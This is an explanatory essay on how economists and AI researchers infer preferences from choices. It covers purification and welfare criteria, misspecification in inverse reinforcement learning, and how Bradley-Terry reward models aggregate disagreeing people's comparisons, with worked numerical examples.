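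If the woman understands the odds and is choosing for herself, her preference for the $45 is evidence that it is better for her. That preference would be weaker evidence if she thought the coin was biased against her. If she understands the odds but gives bad outcomes more weight, Hausman's conditions do not determine whether this is a flaw. He rejects Bleichrodt and colleagues' method as "question-begging", so he would not conclude that the extra weight is a flaw merely because it violates expected utility theory.

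*Eliciting Informed Preferences* (2025) tries to make the conditions easier to meet when processing information about the options takes effort. It proposes adding bets to standard procedures for valuing goods and for voting, and proves that the link between choices and informed preferences can be restored in some applications but not in others. The new procedures have not been tested empirically, and the proofs assume that everyone starts with the same beliefs.

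Brain scans are less likely to reveal which preferences are free of flaws. *Neural Evidence and Behavioural Welfare Economics* (2025) warns that high activity in the striatum, a region involved in valuing options, is not a direct measure of welfare, because that activity depends on context. If Joe's brain responds more strongly to whichever food is at the front of the counter, scans will show the same inconsistency as his choices.

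### What each approach recommends about cigarettes

The woman who buys cigarettes every morning shows how far the advice can differ even when everyone accepts the same description of her behaviour. Suppose a packet gives her 10 units of pleasure today and costs her 15 units of health later, and that she multiplies everything in the future by 0.6. In the morning, buying is worth

10 − 0.6 × 15 = 1,

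so she buys. The night before, the pleasure is in the future too, so buying is worth

0.6 × (10 − 15) = −3,

and she would choose to go without.

Purification would normally treat the 0.6 as a bias and set it to 1, which makes the packet worth −5 and implies that she should not smoke. But Bernheim and Rangel point out that someone could instead defend the morning choice by arguing that people only appreciate a reward properly in the moment. They would leave the two options unranked unless there were a good reason to exclude one of the choices. Hausman could discount the purchase because of her addiction and look at other evidence, including what the cigarettes do to her health.

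Sugden prefers to judge policies by the opportunities they give people. Under his criterion, a person is better off whenever she gains options without losing any. He defends this view on contractarian grounds, meaning that a policy has to be justified to each citizen. He also holds that opportunity comes before welfare.

| Approach | What it assumes | Advice about the cigarettes | Where it gives no advice |
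|---|---|---|---|
| Purification | The neutral parameter values are correct | Don't buy them | Almost nowhere, once the model is fitted |
| Bernheim and Rangel | Choices deserve respect unless there is reason to exclude them | None, unless one choice is excluded | Where the remaining choices conflict |
| Hausman | Preferences are evidence of welfare under suitable conditions | Probably don't buy them | Where the conditions fail and other evidence is unclear |
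| Sugden | More opportunity is better | Keep them available | Where a policy adds some options and removes others |

A minister setting a tobacco tax has to choose a rate, even if it is zero, so an approach that leaves the options unranked is not enough. Purification can produce a rate, but that rate depends on treating the 0.6 as a mistake. If the minister treated it as a considered preference for the present, the same calculation would give no reason to tax the woman for her own good.

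## What does a machine learn when its model of human choice is wrong?

Before a machine can learn from the smoker's purchases, its designer has to answer the minister's question by specifying how the smoker's behaviour depends on what she wants. Inverse reinforcement learning then uses this behavioural model to infer what she wants from what she buys. The model corresponds to the planner in Armstrong and Mindermann's argument, except that the designer fixes it in advance. If her behaviour follows a different rule, the model is misspecified, and the machine may find a reward function that fits everything she does but isn't hers.

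A wrong model of how a person chooses matters little if the machine only has to imitate her, but it matters a great deal if we want to know her preferences. Skalse and Abate (2024) argue in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that no realistic model of human behaviour will be completely accurate, except possibly in very narrow domains. They therefore ask how much error a model can contain before conclusions drawn from it become unreliable.

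### The three standard models

Most methods use one of three behavioural models. All three rely on Q(s, a), the total reward a person can expect if she takes action a in situation s and acts perfectly from then on. Later rewards count for less.

The optimal-choice model assumes that she always takes an action with the highest Q. The Boltzmann model assumes that she usually does:

probability of a in situation s = e^(β × Q(s, a)) / the sum of e^(β × Q(s, b)) over all available actions b.

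The rationality parameter β determines how often she errs. If two routes home are worth 2 and 1 to her, she takes the better one half the time when β is 0, 73% of the time when β is 1, and 95% of the time when β is 3. Using a single β implies that she is as careful about lunch as about her pension when the same amount is at stake. It also implies that the likelihood of an error depends only on how much value she loses by it, so she is no more likely to make a tempting mistake than an equally bad one that doesn't tempt her.

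The maximum causal entropy model assumes that she values unpredictability for its own sake. She maximises the expected sum of

γ^t × (reward at step t + α × entropy of her choice at step t),

where γ is the discount factor, α is a weight, and entropy measures how evenly she spreads her choices. For a single choice, this gives the same probabilities as the Boltzmann model with β = 1/α. The two models differ when one choice leads to another. Suppose one café serves a single dish worth 1 and another serves ten dishes worth 0.9 each. If α and β are both 1 and there is no discounting, a Boltzmann diner chooses the first café 52% of the time, because he expects to order the best dish at either. A diner who maximises causal entropy chooses the second 90% of the time, because being able to choose among ten equally good dishes adds log 10 = 2.3 to its value.

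### The walker and the doughnut

These models normally assume that people discount exponentially, so that each step of delay multiplies a reward by the same factor γ. Behavioural research suggests that people discount more steeply over short delays than long ones. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman therefore analysed inverse reinforcement learning for people whose discounting is roughly hyperbolic. In one of their cases, a walker intends to eat healthily but gives in to temptation when passing a doughnut shop.

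To see what a machine would learn from him, suppose that a healthy meal at a café is worth 12 to him and a doughnut is worth 6. The café is six blocks from his home, and there is a doughnut shop on the way, after four blocks. Another branch of the same shop is three blocks away in the opposite direction. If he values a reward R that is t blocks away at

R / (1 + k × t),

and k is 1, his options look like this:

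| Where he is | Doughnut at the nearer branch | Doughnut on the way | Café |
|---|---|---|---|
| At home | 6/4 = 1.50 | 6/5 = 1.20 | 12/7 = 1.71 |
| Outside the shop on the way | 6/8 = 0.75 | 6/1 = 6.00 | 12/3 = 4.00 |

He sets off for the café, reaches the shop and buys a doughnut.

A machine that assumes optimal choice and is given only the purchase will conclude that he prefers the doughnut to the café meal two blocks further on. If it is also given the route and assumes any discounting at all, no rewards fit his behaviour, because someone who wanted a doughnut would have gone to the nearer branch. The Boltzmann model can fit the route by treating the longer walk as a small random error, but it still favours the conclusion that he likes doughnuts best. A model with hyperbolic discounting and a k of 1 instead implies that the café meal is worth between 1.75 and 3 times as much to him as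 the doughnut.

A machine using the Boltzmann model would tell him about the nearer branch, while one using the hyperbolic model would suggest a street that avoids the shop. But treating the undiscounted values of 12 and 6 as what he really wants is a normative assumption, as is setting the smoker's 0.6 to 1.

### How much error each model tolerates

*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2023) works out exactly which errors the standard models can tolerate when the machine has unlimited data. It uses two criteria for success: the weaker requires the inferred rewards to have the same best policies as the true rewards, and the stronger requires them to rank all policies in the same order.

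| Model the machine assumes | When it still finds the best policies | When it still ranks all policies correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal choice | Never | Never |
| Boltzmann | The person takes every action sometimes, and her most likely actions are exactly the best ones | Only β is wrong |
| Maximum causal entropy | No simple description | Only α is wrong |

Suppose soup is worth 3 to a woman, salad 2 and cake 0. She picks soup 80% of the time and otherwise picks salad or cake at random. A machine that assumes Boltzmann choice will correctly infer that she likes soup best. But because she picks salad and cake equally often, it will also infer that she likes them equally. If the kitchen runs out of soup, the machine may bring her cake even though she prefers salad.

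The optimal-choice model does worse than the Boltzmann model. Even if it is correct and she picks soup every time, her choices cannot show whether she prefers salad to cake. Under the Boltzmann model, her mistakes provide information about how she ranks salad and cake, provided that she makes them in the way the model assumes.

The condition for the Boltzmann model allows a lot of random error but excludes many systematic errors. Outside the shop, the walker is more likely to buy a doughnut than to walk on to the café, even though the café is worth twice as much to him. A machine that assumes Boltzmann choice is therefore not guaranteed to find even his best option.

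### Wrong discounting and wrong beliefs

None of the models tolerates a wrong discount factor, or a wrong account of what actions lead to, even under the weaker standard. In 2023, Skalse and Abate presumed that if these were nearly right, the inferred rewards would be nearly right too, but in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) they proved that this is not guaranteed. They measured the distance between two reward functions on a scale from 0, where both rank all policies in the same order, to 1, where they rank them in opposite orders. At 0.5, the two are practically unrelated. Even if the assumed discount factor is only slightly wrong, the distance between the inferred and true rewards can be at least 0.5.

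To see why, suppose a woman can go straight home, which is worth 0, or go to the gym first. Going to the gym costs her 1, and going home afterwards is worth 2. Her discount factor is 0.90, so the gym is worth

−1 + 0.90 × 2 = 0.8,

and she goes. A machine that assumes a discount factor of 0.91 could explain her behaviour equally well with rewards of −909.2 and 1,000, because

−909.2 + 0.91 × 1,000 = 0.8.

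But with her real discount factor, these rewards total −909.2 + 0.90 × 1,000 = −9.2, which implies that she should skip the gym. If the machine had assumed a discount factor of 0.901, larger rewards would have produced the same reversal.

A similar problem arises when the machine is wrong about what the person expects her actions to do. Skalse and Abate describe a slippery grid on which an agent that tries to move right has a one-third chance each of moving right, up and right, or down and right. Suppose one reward function gives 1 for each of these moves, and another gives −1 for moving straight right and 2 for each diagonal move. The average is 1 in both cases, so the agent behaves identically under either function. Without slipping, though, moving right would earn 1 under the first function and −1 under the second. The same confusion could arise if the person wrongly believed the ground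 was icy, so this is a version of Hausman's wax apple example.

Errors in measuring behaviour can also reverse the preference a machine infers. If a woman values tea 0.02 more than coffee, a Boltzmann model with a β of 1 predicts that she picks tea 50.5% of the time, compared with 49.5% if she values coffee 0.02 more. A one-point error in measuring her behaviour is therefore enough to confuse the two preferences. Requiring large rewards does not solve the problem, because adding 100 to the value of both drinks leaves the probabilities unchanged. Skalse and Abate proved that no continuous behavioural model can rule out such reversals, and the Boltzmann and maximum causal entropy models are both continuous.

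These theorems describe worst cases, and one troublesome pair of reward functions is enough to remove a guarantee. Few people would believe that entering a gym carries a penalty of 909 units, and a machine biased toward small rewards would not infer it. The tea drinker would also lose little if a machine got her preference wrong. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that restricting the possible reward functions might avoid some of their negative results, but the designer then has to be sure that the true one is still among them.

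Hong, Bhatia and Dragan studied in 2022 how errors in the human model affect errors in the inferred reward. Skalse and Abate object that this analysis assumes a unique best-fitting reward function, which real problems seldom have, and often relies on a technical condition that may not hold in practice. They also object to measuring the error by the ordinary distance between the true and inferred rewards. By that measure, rewards of 0.01 and −0.01 are very close but lead to opposite actions. Rewards of 1 and 100 lead to the same action but are far apart.

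### Options that the person did not notice

A machine can also be wrong about what someone was choosing between. Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2020), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, give the example of a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts in flashy packaging. A cheaper packet with more peanuts is on the shelf, but she doesn't notice it, so her purchase doesn't show which packet she prefers. A machine that assumes she compared them will take it as evidence that she likes flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

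The Boltzmann formula determines how strong this false evidence is. Suppose either the cheap packet or the flashy one is worth 2 more to her, and the machine has to infer which. With a β of 1, the formula gives her a 12% chance of buying the flashy packet in the first case and an 88% chance in the second. Her purchase therefore counts as roughly seven-to-one evidence for the wrong answer.

Freedman and colleagues tested how much harm such errors do, using simulated people on four grids of 20 by 20 squares. Some squares contained lava, and one corner contained a goal worth a reward of 2. Each simulated person demonstrated the best path available to them, and a machine inferred how they felt about lava and about spending time on the grid. The researchers varied which paths were available to the person and which ones the machine thought were available. Regret is the reward a machine loses by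 having the wrong list of paths instead of the right one.

| Best path available to the person? | The machine's list of paths | Average regret |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Some real options missing | 0.04 |
| Yes | Extra options added | −0.04 |
| Yes | Some missing and some added | −0.001 |
| No | Extra options added | 0.228 |
| No | Some missing and some added | 2.059 |

In every row the median regret was 0, so the wrong list often made no difference to what the machine did. Negative regret means the error happened to help, for example by making the machine more confident in the right answer. The first two rows mirror each other because swapping the person's list with the machine's turns one kind of error into the other. Freedman and colleagues proved that the expected regret is exactly zero if the person would demonstrate the same path with either list and both kinds of error are equally likely.

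The bottom row has a much higher average because of a few cases with very high regret, the worst being 24.7. In these cases, the person had only poor paths to choose from, and the one they demonstrated was the worst on the machine's list. If the person takes a long path through lava and every other path on the list is better, the machine infers that they prefer long paths and lava.

Even a seemingly trivial error can be harmful. On a fifth grid, the simulated person considered only paths that ended at the goal, because people tend to take "goal" to mean "end". A path that avoided the lava without reaching the goal would have been better. The machine treated this path as one the person had considered and rejected, and its regret was 0.666.

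Freedman and colleagues suggest giving the machine a longer list when in doubt, because extra options did less damage on average than a mixture of extra and missing ones. This seems sensible for their grids, where they mostly drew the lists at random, but it would not help with the peanuts. The machine's list was already longer than the shopper's, and lengthening it would only add more packets that she had supposedly rejected.

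### Judging clips by rewards or by mistakes

Machines can also learn from comparisons. Researchers show someone two short clips of behaviour, ask which is better, and fit a reward function to the answers. Developers have used this method to train large language models, usually with comparisons from many people. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, questioned its usual behavioural model, in which people prefer the clip with the higher total reward:

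probability of preferring clip 1 = 1 / (1 + e^−(total reward of clip 1 − total reward of clip 2)).

Suppose a delivery van is five steps from its destination and each step has a reward of −1. In one clip it drives two steps towards the destination, and in the other it drives two steps away. Both clips have a total reward of −2, so the model predicts that people will split evenly between them.

Knox and colleagues proposed that people instead prefer the clip with less regret, meaning that it falls less far short of the best possible behaviour. If V is the most reward that the van can still earn from a given position, and chance plays no part,

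regret = V at the start − (total reward of the clip + V at the end).

V is −5 at the start. After driving towards the destination it is −3, so the regret is −5 − (−2 − 3) = 0. After driving away it is −7, so the regret is −5 − (−2 − 7) = 4. The same formula, applied to these regrets with their signs reversed, predicts that 98% of people will prefer the first clip.

The researchers tested both models with people recruited online. Participants learned to play a delivery game on a 10-by-10 grid, in which reaching the destination earned $50, hitting a sheep cost $50, and each step cost a little. Each participant then compared 40 to 50 pairs of clips. The researchers excluded people who misunderstood the game or preferred hitting a sheep, which left 1,812 answers from 50 people.

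On answers not used to fit the models, the regret model had an average loss of 0.57, compared with 0.62 for the total-reward model and 0.69 for guessing. These losses correspond to typical probabilities of about 57%, 54% and 50% for the actual answers. The regret model was better, but neither model predicted individual answers well.

The choice of model made more difference to the behaviour that the machine learned, at least when data were scarce. With about 90 answers or fewer, the regret model led to nearly optimal driving more often than the total-reward model did, while both models always did so with about 180 or more. Knox and colleagues had also collected some of the comparisons solely to help the total-reward model. Without them, that model had led to worse driving than a random policy.

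Unlimited comparisons provably identify the best policies if people judge by regret, but can fail to if people judge by total reward. For example, changing the reward per step from −1 to +1 adds the same amount to every clip of equal length, so the predicted answers stay the same. But with +1 per step, a delivery van's best policy is to avoid its destination for as long as possible.

When people compare clips by total reward, their choices can also hide their attitudes to risk. Suppose an action has an even chance of winning 11 or losing 10, and the alternative is worth 0. People who always prefer the clip with the higher total will rank winning above 0 and 0 above losing. They would give the same ranking if the prize were 9, even though the action would then be worse than the alternative on average. Their rankings show only the order of the outcomes (ordinal utility), but deciding whether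 to take the risk also depends on how far apart the outcomes are (cardinal utility).

The regret model also implicitly assumes that people can recognise the best behaviour when they see it. Participants in the delivery game had just practised and knew what every square was worth, but someone comparing two plans for treating a rare disease may be unable to tell which one contains the mistake.

### People who are still learning

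The Boltzmann model also assumes that people know how good each action is, even when they choose badly. But a person who has just subscribed to a film service may not yet know whether she likes thrillers. Abdel Sadek and colleagues show that what a machine can learn from her choices depends on how she learns what she likes.

Suppose we assume only that a viewer's average shortfall from the best fixed strategy shrinks towards zero. A machine can then learn which film genre she likes best, but often little else. If she watches a thriller every night, she may enjoy thrillers and dislike everything else, or she may enjoy all genres equally. Her behaviour is perfect in both cases, so no method can tell them apart. The machine can still do well by recommending the genre she watched last. If each night's reward lies between 0 and 1, the machine's total shortfall is at most 1 more than hers.

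A learner who settles into Boltzmann choice reveals more, because she keeps watching the genres she likes less. The machine can estimate her rewards from how often she watches each one:

estimated reward = (log of the genre's share − average of the logs) / β.

If she watches thrillers 60% of the time, comedies 30% and documentaries 10%, and β is 1, the estimates are 0.83, 0.14 and −0.96. Her early experiments distort the shares, but their influence fades. Abdel Sadek and colleagues proved a bound on the error. It implies that the average error shrinks towards zero if she learns fast enough and keeps watching every genre. The bound is weak for genres she rarely watches.

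A machine learns more from someone who keeps making mistakes because the Boltzmann model converts the frequency of each mistake into an estimate of how bad it is. But if someone watches documentaries only because they start automatically, the same formula will overstate how much that person likes them. Abdel Sadek and colleagues also point out that a perfect Boltzmann chooser would have to know the exact value of every action, which fits poorly with using the model for people of limited rationality. Their results are theoretical, and they have not yet tested them on real learners.

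### When a richer model helps

Making the behavioural model more realistic often helps. Skalse and Abate cite experiments by Chan and co-authors with many models from behavioural psychology. Wrong models sometimes led to large errors in the inferred rewards, but the errors shrank as the models became more accurate. These results are more encouraging than the worst-case theorems but don't contradict them, because typical errors can shrink even when there is no guarantee that they will.

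The regret model improved matters without adding any parameters, since it only changed how the reward function leads to an answer. A model with extra parameters is riskier, because the data have to determine those as well. The walker shows what this requires. Suppose the machine allows for hyperbolic discounting but doesn't know k. If it sees only the purchase, it can conclude no more than

value of doughnut > value of café meal / (1 + 2k).

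If k is 0, he prefers the doughnut. If k is 1, the meal could be worth almost three times as much. By adding k, the designer avoids the earlier wrong conclusion but can't tell which he prefers.

The route changes this. He passed up the nearer doughnut in order to head for the café, so if he is at all impatient,

(1 + 6k) / (1 + 3k) < value of café meal / value of doughnut < 1 + 2k.

Both inequalities can hold only if k is above 1/6, and the meal must then be worth at least a third more than the doughnut. The machine still can't determine how much more, since the meal could be worth anywhere from 1.75 to 3 times as much as the doughnut if k is 1, and from 1.94 to 11 times as much if k is 5. But it can now infer that he values the meal more, provided that the hyperbolic formula is right and that he didn't just change his mind when he smelled the doughnuts.

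A strict model can also be useful because it sometimes fails visibly. Freedman and colleagues recommend that a machine fall back on a safe default when a person makes a choice that its model ruled out. The optimal-choice model fails visibly on the walker, because no rewards fit his route. The Boltzmann model gives every action some probability, so it never rules out what he did. To find out whether it is wrong, a designer has to check whether the walker's supposed errors follow a pattern. If he buys a doughnut every time he sets out for the café, but never sets out for the nearer branch, random error is a poor explanation.

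## What does a single score assume about many people's preferences?

Developers of language models collect comparisons from many people and usually fit one score to all the comparisons, as if one person had made them. The behavioural model can be wrong about the group even if it is right about each person.

### How comparisons become scores

A language model first learns to predict the next word in a huge collection of documents, and then to imitate good example answers. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026) describes the step that usually follows, in which people compare answers. Suppose a student asks how to reply to a professor about a late assignment. One answer suggests apologising and promising a new date, while the other says that professors just have to deal with it. People pick the answer they prefer, and a separate reward model learns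 to score answers so that the preferred ones tend to score higher. Developers then train the language model to write answers with high scores, with a penalty for moving too far from how it wrote before. Another method, direct preference optimisation, adjusts the language model without a separate reward model, but it assumes the same link between scores and choices.

That link is the Bradley-Terry model. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two answers,

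probability of preferring A to B = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))).

This is the Boltzmann model for a choice between two options. Zeng and colleagues derive the formula by assuming that a person perceives each answer's score plus a random error, with the errors drawn independently from the same distribution.

The formula makes several assumptions about the people doing the comparing:

- **One scale.** A single number captures everything that matters about an answer, so enough politeness can make up for any lack of accuracy.
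- **Transitivity.** If most people prefer A to B and B to C, most must prefer A to C. The formula even fixes the size of the majority: if the first two are 73%, which is a lead of 1 point each, the third must be a lead of 2 points, or 88%.
- **Independence from other options.** The odds between A and B depend only on their own scores, whatever other answers people have seen. Multinomial logit makes the same assumption about breakfast cereals.
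- **One population.** Everyone shares the same scores. If 27% of people choose B, the model treats them as having made random errors, not as wanting something different.

### Three people who disagree in a circle

The last assumption can fail even when everyone is perfectly consistent. Here are three people's rankings of three answers:

| | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | A | B | C |
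| Person 2 | B | C | A |
| Person 3 | C | A | B |

Persons 1 and 3 prefer A to B, persons 1 and 2 prefer B to C, and persons 2 and 3 prefer C to A. If we pick one of the three at random, each of these preferences has a probability of 2/3. To fit them, r(A) would have to be higher than r(B), r(B) higher than r(C), and r(C) higher than r(A), which is impossible. The best-fitting scores are all equal, so the model predicts 50% for every pair, just as it would if all three people were indifferent.

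The formula can also fail when disagreement doesn't produce a cycle. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) proves that people with different preferences who each follow the Bradley-Terry model do not, in general, follow it as a group. For example, if half of a group gives A, B and C scores of 4, 2 and 0, and the other half likes them all equally, then 69% of choices favour A over B and 69% favour B over C. The formula implies that 83% will favour A over C, but only 74% do.

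### The scores follow a voting rule

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proves that when people differ in ways the data don't record, the fitted scores rank answers by Borda count, provided that the data are unlimited and every pair is compared equally often. Borda count is a voting rule that scores each answer by the share of people who prefer it to an alternative, averaged over all the alternatives.

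Suppose three people in a group of five rank the answers A, B, C, and the other two rank them B, C, A. The table shows how many people prefer the answer in each row to the one in each column.

| | A | B | C | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| B | 40% | | 100% | 70% |
| C | 40% | 0% | | 20% |

Most people prefer A to either of the others, but B has the highest Borda count because everyone prefers it to C. The Bradley-Terry model therefore gives B the highest score. It predicts that 58% of people prefer B to A, but 60% actually prefer A to B.

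If the developers had never asked about C, A would have won, even though nobody likes C best. Shirali and colleagues give an example in which raising one answer's share of the comparisons from 2% to 4% reverses the ranking of the other two. Collecting more data doesn't help, because the result depends on which answers people compare.

People can also gain by lying. If the three who like A best claimed to prefer C to B, B's Borda count would fall to 40% and A would win.

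Comparisons also leave out how strongly people feel. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises school students on college admissions. Suppose 80% of its users have well-off parents and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which help low-income students in the United States pay for college. If the information costs each of them 1 unit of utility and is worth 20 to everyone else, its average value is

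0.8 × (−1) + 0.2 × 20 = 3.2.

But 80% of the comparisons favour leaving the information out, so the chatbot learns to omit it. If the information were worth only 2 to the low-income students, its average value would be −0.4 and omitting it would be right by this measure, yet the comparisons would be exactly the same. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that no method can always recover the ranking by average utility from comparisons like these, however many there are.

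Average utility is not obviously the right target, since different people's utilities have no common unit. Shirali and colleagues defend it for cases where each person follows the Bradley-Terry model. Under that model, each person's unit depends on how consistently they choose, so someone who answers decisively counts as caring more than someone who wavers. Siththaranjan and colleagues also warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

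The two rules can differ even when no group is in the majority. In one of Shirali and colleagues' examples, a third of people strongly prefer long summaries, a third strongly prefer short ones, and the rest slightly prefer medium ones. The medium summary has the lowest average reward, but it wins 50.3% of comparisons with each of the others, so it gets the highest fitted score.

The unrecorded difference may also lie in the instructions people received. Siththaranjan and colleagues used a public data set in which people judged half of the comparisons for helpfulness and the other half for harmlessness. They tested the resulting scores on prompts written to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. With a score trained on both halves, the harmful answer ranked above a safe one 25% of the time, compared with 4% for a score trained only on the harmlessness half. But the harmlessness score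 was useless for judging helpfulness, so the developers could not have used that half alone.

### Can comparisons reveal the types of people?

Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2025) showed in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* that if each person compares only one pair of answers, it can be impossible to identify groups with different preferences from the comparisons, even with infinitely many people. For example, if half of them like long answers and the other half dislike them equally strongly, every pair splits people 50–50, just as it would if nobody cared about length. The proof relies on this symmetry, so single comparisons might still reveal other mixtures of preferences.

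Asking each person to choose the best of three answers solves the problem. Suppose a short, a medium and a long answer have scores of 0, 2 and 4 for half of the group and 4, 2 and 0 for the other half. The short and long answers will each get 44% of the choices and the medium one 12%, whereas people who didn't care about length would choose each one a third of the time. Chidambaram and colleagues use a theorem from economics to show that such choices identify the whole mixture, provided that the scores are weighted sums of known features and the answers vary enough.

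A 50–50 split can come from two groups with opposite tastes, but Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026) point out in *What Does Disagreement Mean?* that everyone might instead be choosing at random, or that nobody might have a preference and the form forced them to pick. Asking each person the same question twice helps to tell these cases apart. If people have firm but opposite views, two randomly chosen people disagree half the time, but each person gives the same answer both times. If everyone chooses at random, people contradict themselves as often as they disagree with each other. To distinguish random choosers from people with no preference, the developer also has to let people abstain.

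Saravanan and colleagues confirmed this in simulations, but they assume a person's two answers are independent once we know her type. A person may remember her first answer and repeat it to seem consistent, which would make a random choice look like a firm view.

### Separate scores for different groups

The simplest way to drop the assumption of one population is to fit a separate set of scores for each type of person. Chidambaram and colleagues' method alternates between estimating the probability that each person belongs to each type and retraining a language model for each type, weighting people's choices by those probabilities. For example, suppose two types are equally common and a woman makes a choice that has an 80% probability under the first type and 40% under the second. The probability that she belongs to the first type is then 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.4) = 67%. After three such choices,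 it is 89%.

The developer now has to record which comparisons came from the same person, decide how many types to allow, and train a language model for each type. Someone must also choose which model a new user gets. If the user's type is unknown, Chidambaram and colleagues suggest merging the models into one that limits the loss to the worst-served type. They report that training on choices among three answers worked better than training on pairs.

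Some difficulties remain even when developers know everyone's type. Shirali and colleagues studied methods that, like direct preference optimisation, do not use a reward model. They proved that such a method is guaranteed to find the policy with the best average reward only by ignoring the pairs on which the types disagree, even if every type has judged every pair. To use all the data, developers have to train a separate reward model for each type.

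Sun, Xu and Wei (2026) point out in *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* that people of a new type may also require new data and retraining. They instead trained a model to infer a new person's scores from a few of that person's choices. Choices alone were not enough, though they proved this only for a very simple network. Adding the time each choice took made correct inference possible, because a slow choice suggests that the person found the answers nearly equal. They report substantial improvements on simulated and real human decisions, but most existing collections of comparisons would need new data on response times.

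Siththaranjan and colleagues suggest a less demanding change: give each answer a range of possible scores and judge it by the low end. This doesn't require knowing who made each comparison. On the prompts designed to trick a chatbot, it reduced the preference for harmful answers from 25% to 13%, while accuracy about helpfulness fell only from 68% to 66%. Judging answers by the average of the range gave 32% on the same prompts, so the improvement came from using the low end.

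### Models that allow cycles

General preference models drop transitivity. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity*, explain that these models describe each answer with 2d numbers instead of one, where the developer chooses d. When d is 1, we can picture the answers as points on a circle and replace the difference in scores in the Bradley-Terry formula with

k × sin(angle of the second answer − angle of the first).

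With A at 0°, B at 120°, C at 240° and k set to 0.8, the result is 0.69 each for A over B, B over C and C over A. The formula turns 0.69 into a probability of 2/3, so the model fits our three people exactly.

But the circle can't also represent a fourth answer that most people prefer to all three. On the circle, an answer beats only those in the half-circle ahead of it, and three points spaced 120° apart don't fit in a half-circle. Huang and colleagues prove that representing a cycle together with a clear winner requires a d above 1, and that for any fixed d, there are cycles to which no winner can be added. They propose a hybrid that adds an ordinary score to the cyclic part, so a clear winner can have a high score.

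The hybrid beat both of its parts on RewardBench 2, a test of reward models, in one case by 1.23%. This is weak evidence that cycles are common, because the gain is small and Huang and colleagues single out the hybrid's results on ties, where several answers are about equally good. Combined with a new training method, the hybrid also produced a language model that won up to 44.75% of its comparisons on the AlpacaEval 2.0 benchmark, well above the rivals they tested. However, a language model judges those comparisons, so the result shows little about how well the method serves people who disagree.

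Nash learning from human feedback, which Munos and co-authors proposed in 2024, doesn't give each answer a score. *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment* (Koriyama and Liang, 2026) describes the method in two steps. The developer first trains a model to predict which of two answers people will prefer. The language model then learns a policy that does well against the strongest possible rival policy, with a penalty for moving too far from its starting point. Without the penalty, the ideal policy wins at least half of its comparisons with any other policy.

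For the three people whose preferences form a circle, the ideal policy gives each answer a third of the time. A policy that always gave A would lose two-thirds of its comparisons to one that always gave C. For the group of five, the ideal policy always gives A, which most people prefer to B and to C. Nash learning avoids the contradictions of a single score, but it doesn't measure how much an answer matters to each person. It would still leave out the Pell Grants, because 80% of users prefer an answer without them.

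It also makes the results harder to interpret, since no number represents how good an answer is. If the preference model has to read two answers together, comparing ten answers with each other takes 45 predictions instead of ten scores, although general preference models avoid most of this extra computation. Koriyama and Liang add that preparing for the strongest rival is pessimistic, and they doubt that this is always the right aim for a language model.

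### When one score is enough

A single score works well when people want roughly the same thing and differ only by chance. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that the fitted scores rank answers by average utility if people's deviations from the average are independent between answers and follow the same well-behaved distribution for each answer. These conditions might nearly hold for the replies to the professor, but they don't hold for the advice about Pell Grants, because people differ much more about it than about most other advice.

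A more general model also doesn't help if the Bradley-Terry formula already fits the group's choices. Koriyama and Liang show that when every pairwise preference depends only on the difference between two scores, Nash learning gives the same policy as ordinary training. If the preferences depart only slightly from this pattern, the single-score solution is still a good first approximation. The two methods can disagree even when the preferences contain no cycles. The group of five has none, but the fitted scores favour B and Nash learning favours A.

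Shirali and colleagues also note that a single policy for everyone may be better than personalised ones when a shared standard of truth or safety matters more than individual taste. Developers who use a single policy still have to choose a rule for combining people's preferences, and if they fit one score, they use Borda count by default.

Developers can check for hidden disagreement before choosing a richer model. In an experiment by Siththaranjan and colleagues, differences between the answers explained 89% of the variation in estimated scores when people judged only helpfulness, and 77% when they judged only harmlessness. The share fell to 53% when the two sets of judgments were combined, a sign that the comparisons mixed different standards.

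## How does the choice of model shape beliefs about human values?

A single score can hide a conflict within one person as easily as a disagreement between several people. People who think in terms of utility functions may start to expect certain things of the person whose choices they are modelling, even though fitting a function to those choices doesn't commit them to a theory of human values. The table lists four features of a utility function and the belief each one encourages.

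| Feature | Belief it invites | What the mathematics requires |
|---|---|---|
| Complete preferences | Every value has an exchange rate | The person ranks every pair of options, for whatever reason |
| Fixed numbers | Values stay the same and are waiting to be found | The numbers hold for the choices in the model, which may cover one afternoon |
| A single scale | More is always better | Preferred options get higher numbers, whatever they contain |
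| Preferences as the only input | Values are nothing but preferences | Nothing about where preferences come from |

### Does every value have an exchange rate?

Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, give the example of someone who can stay in a democratic country and face a severe risk of poverty, or move to a country that offers material security but no political freedom. If she thinks about it for months and finds neither option better, a utility function can represent this only by giving both options the same number.

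Philosophers test this with the small-improvement argument. Suppose her employer offers her an extra $100 a month if she stays. She clearly prefers staying with the raise to staying without it, so if staying and moving were equally good, the raise would settle the matter:

u(stay with raise) > u(stay) = u(move).

But she may still find neither option better. In that case she never found them equally good, and no utility function fits her judgements. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues call this a preferential gap and cite experiments as evidence that people have them.

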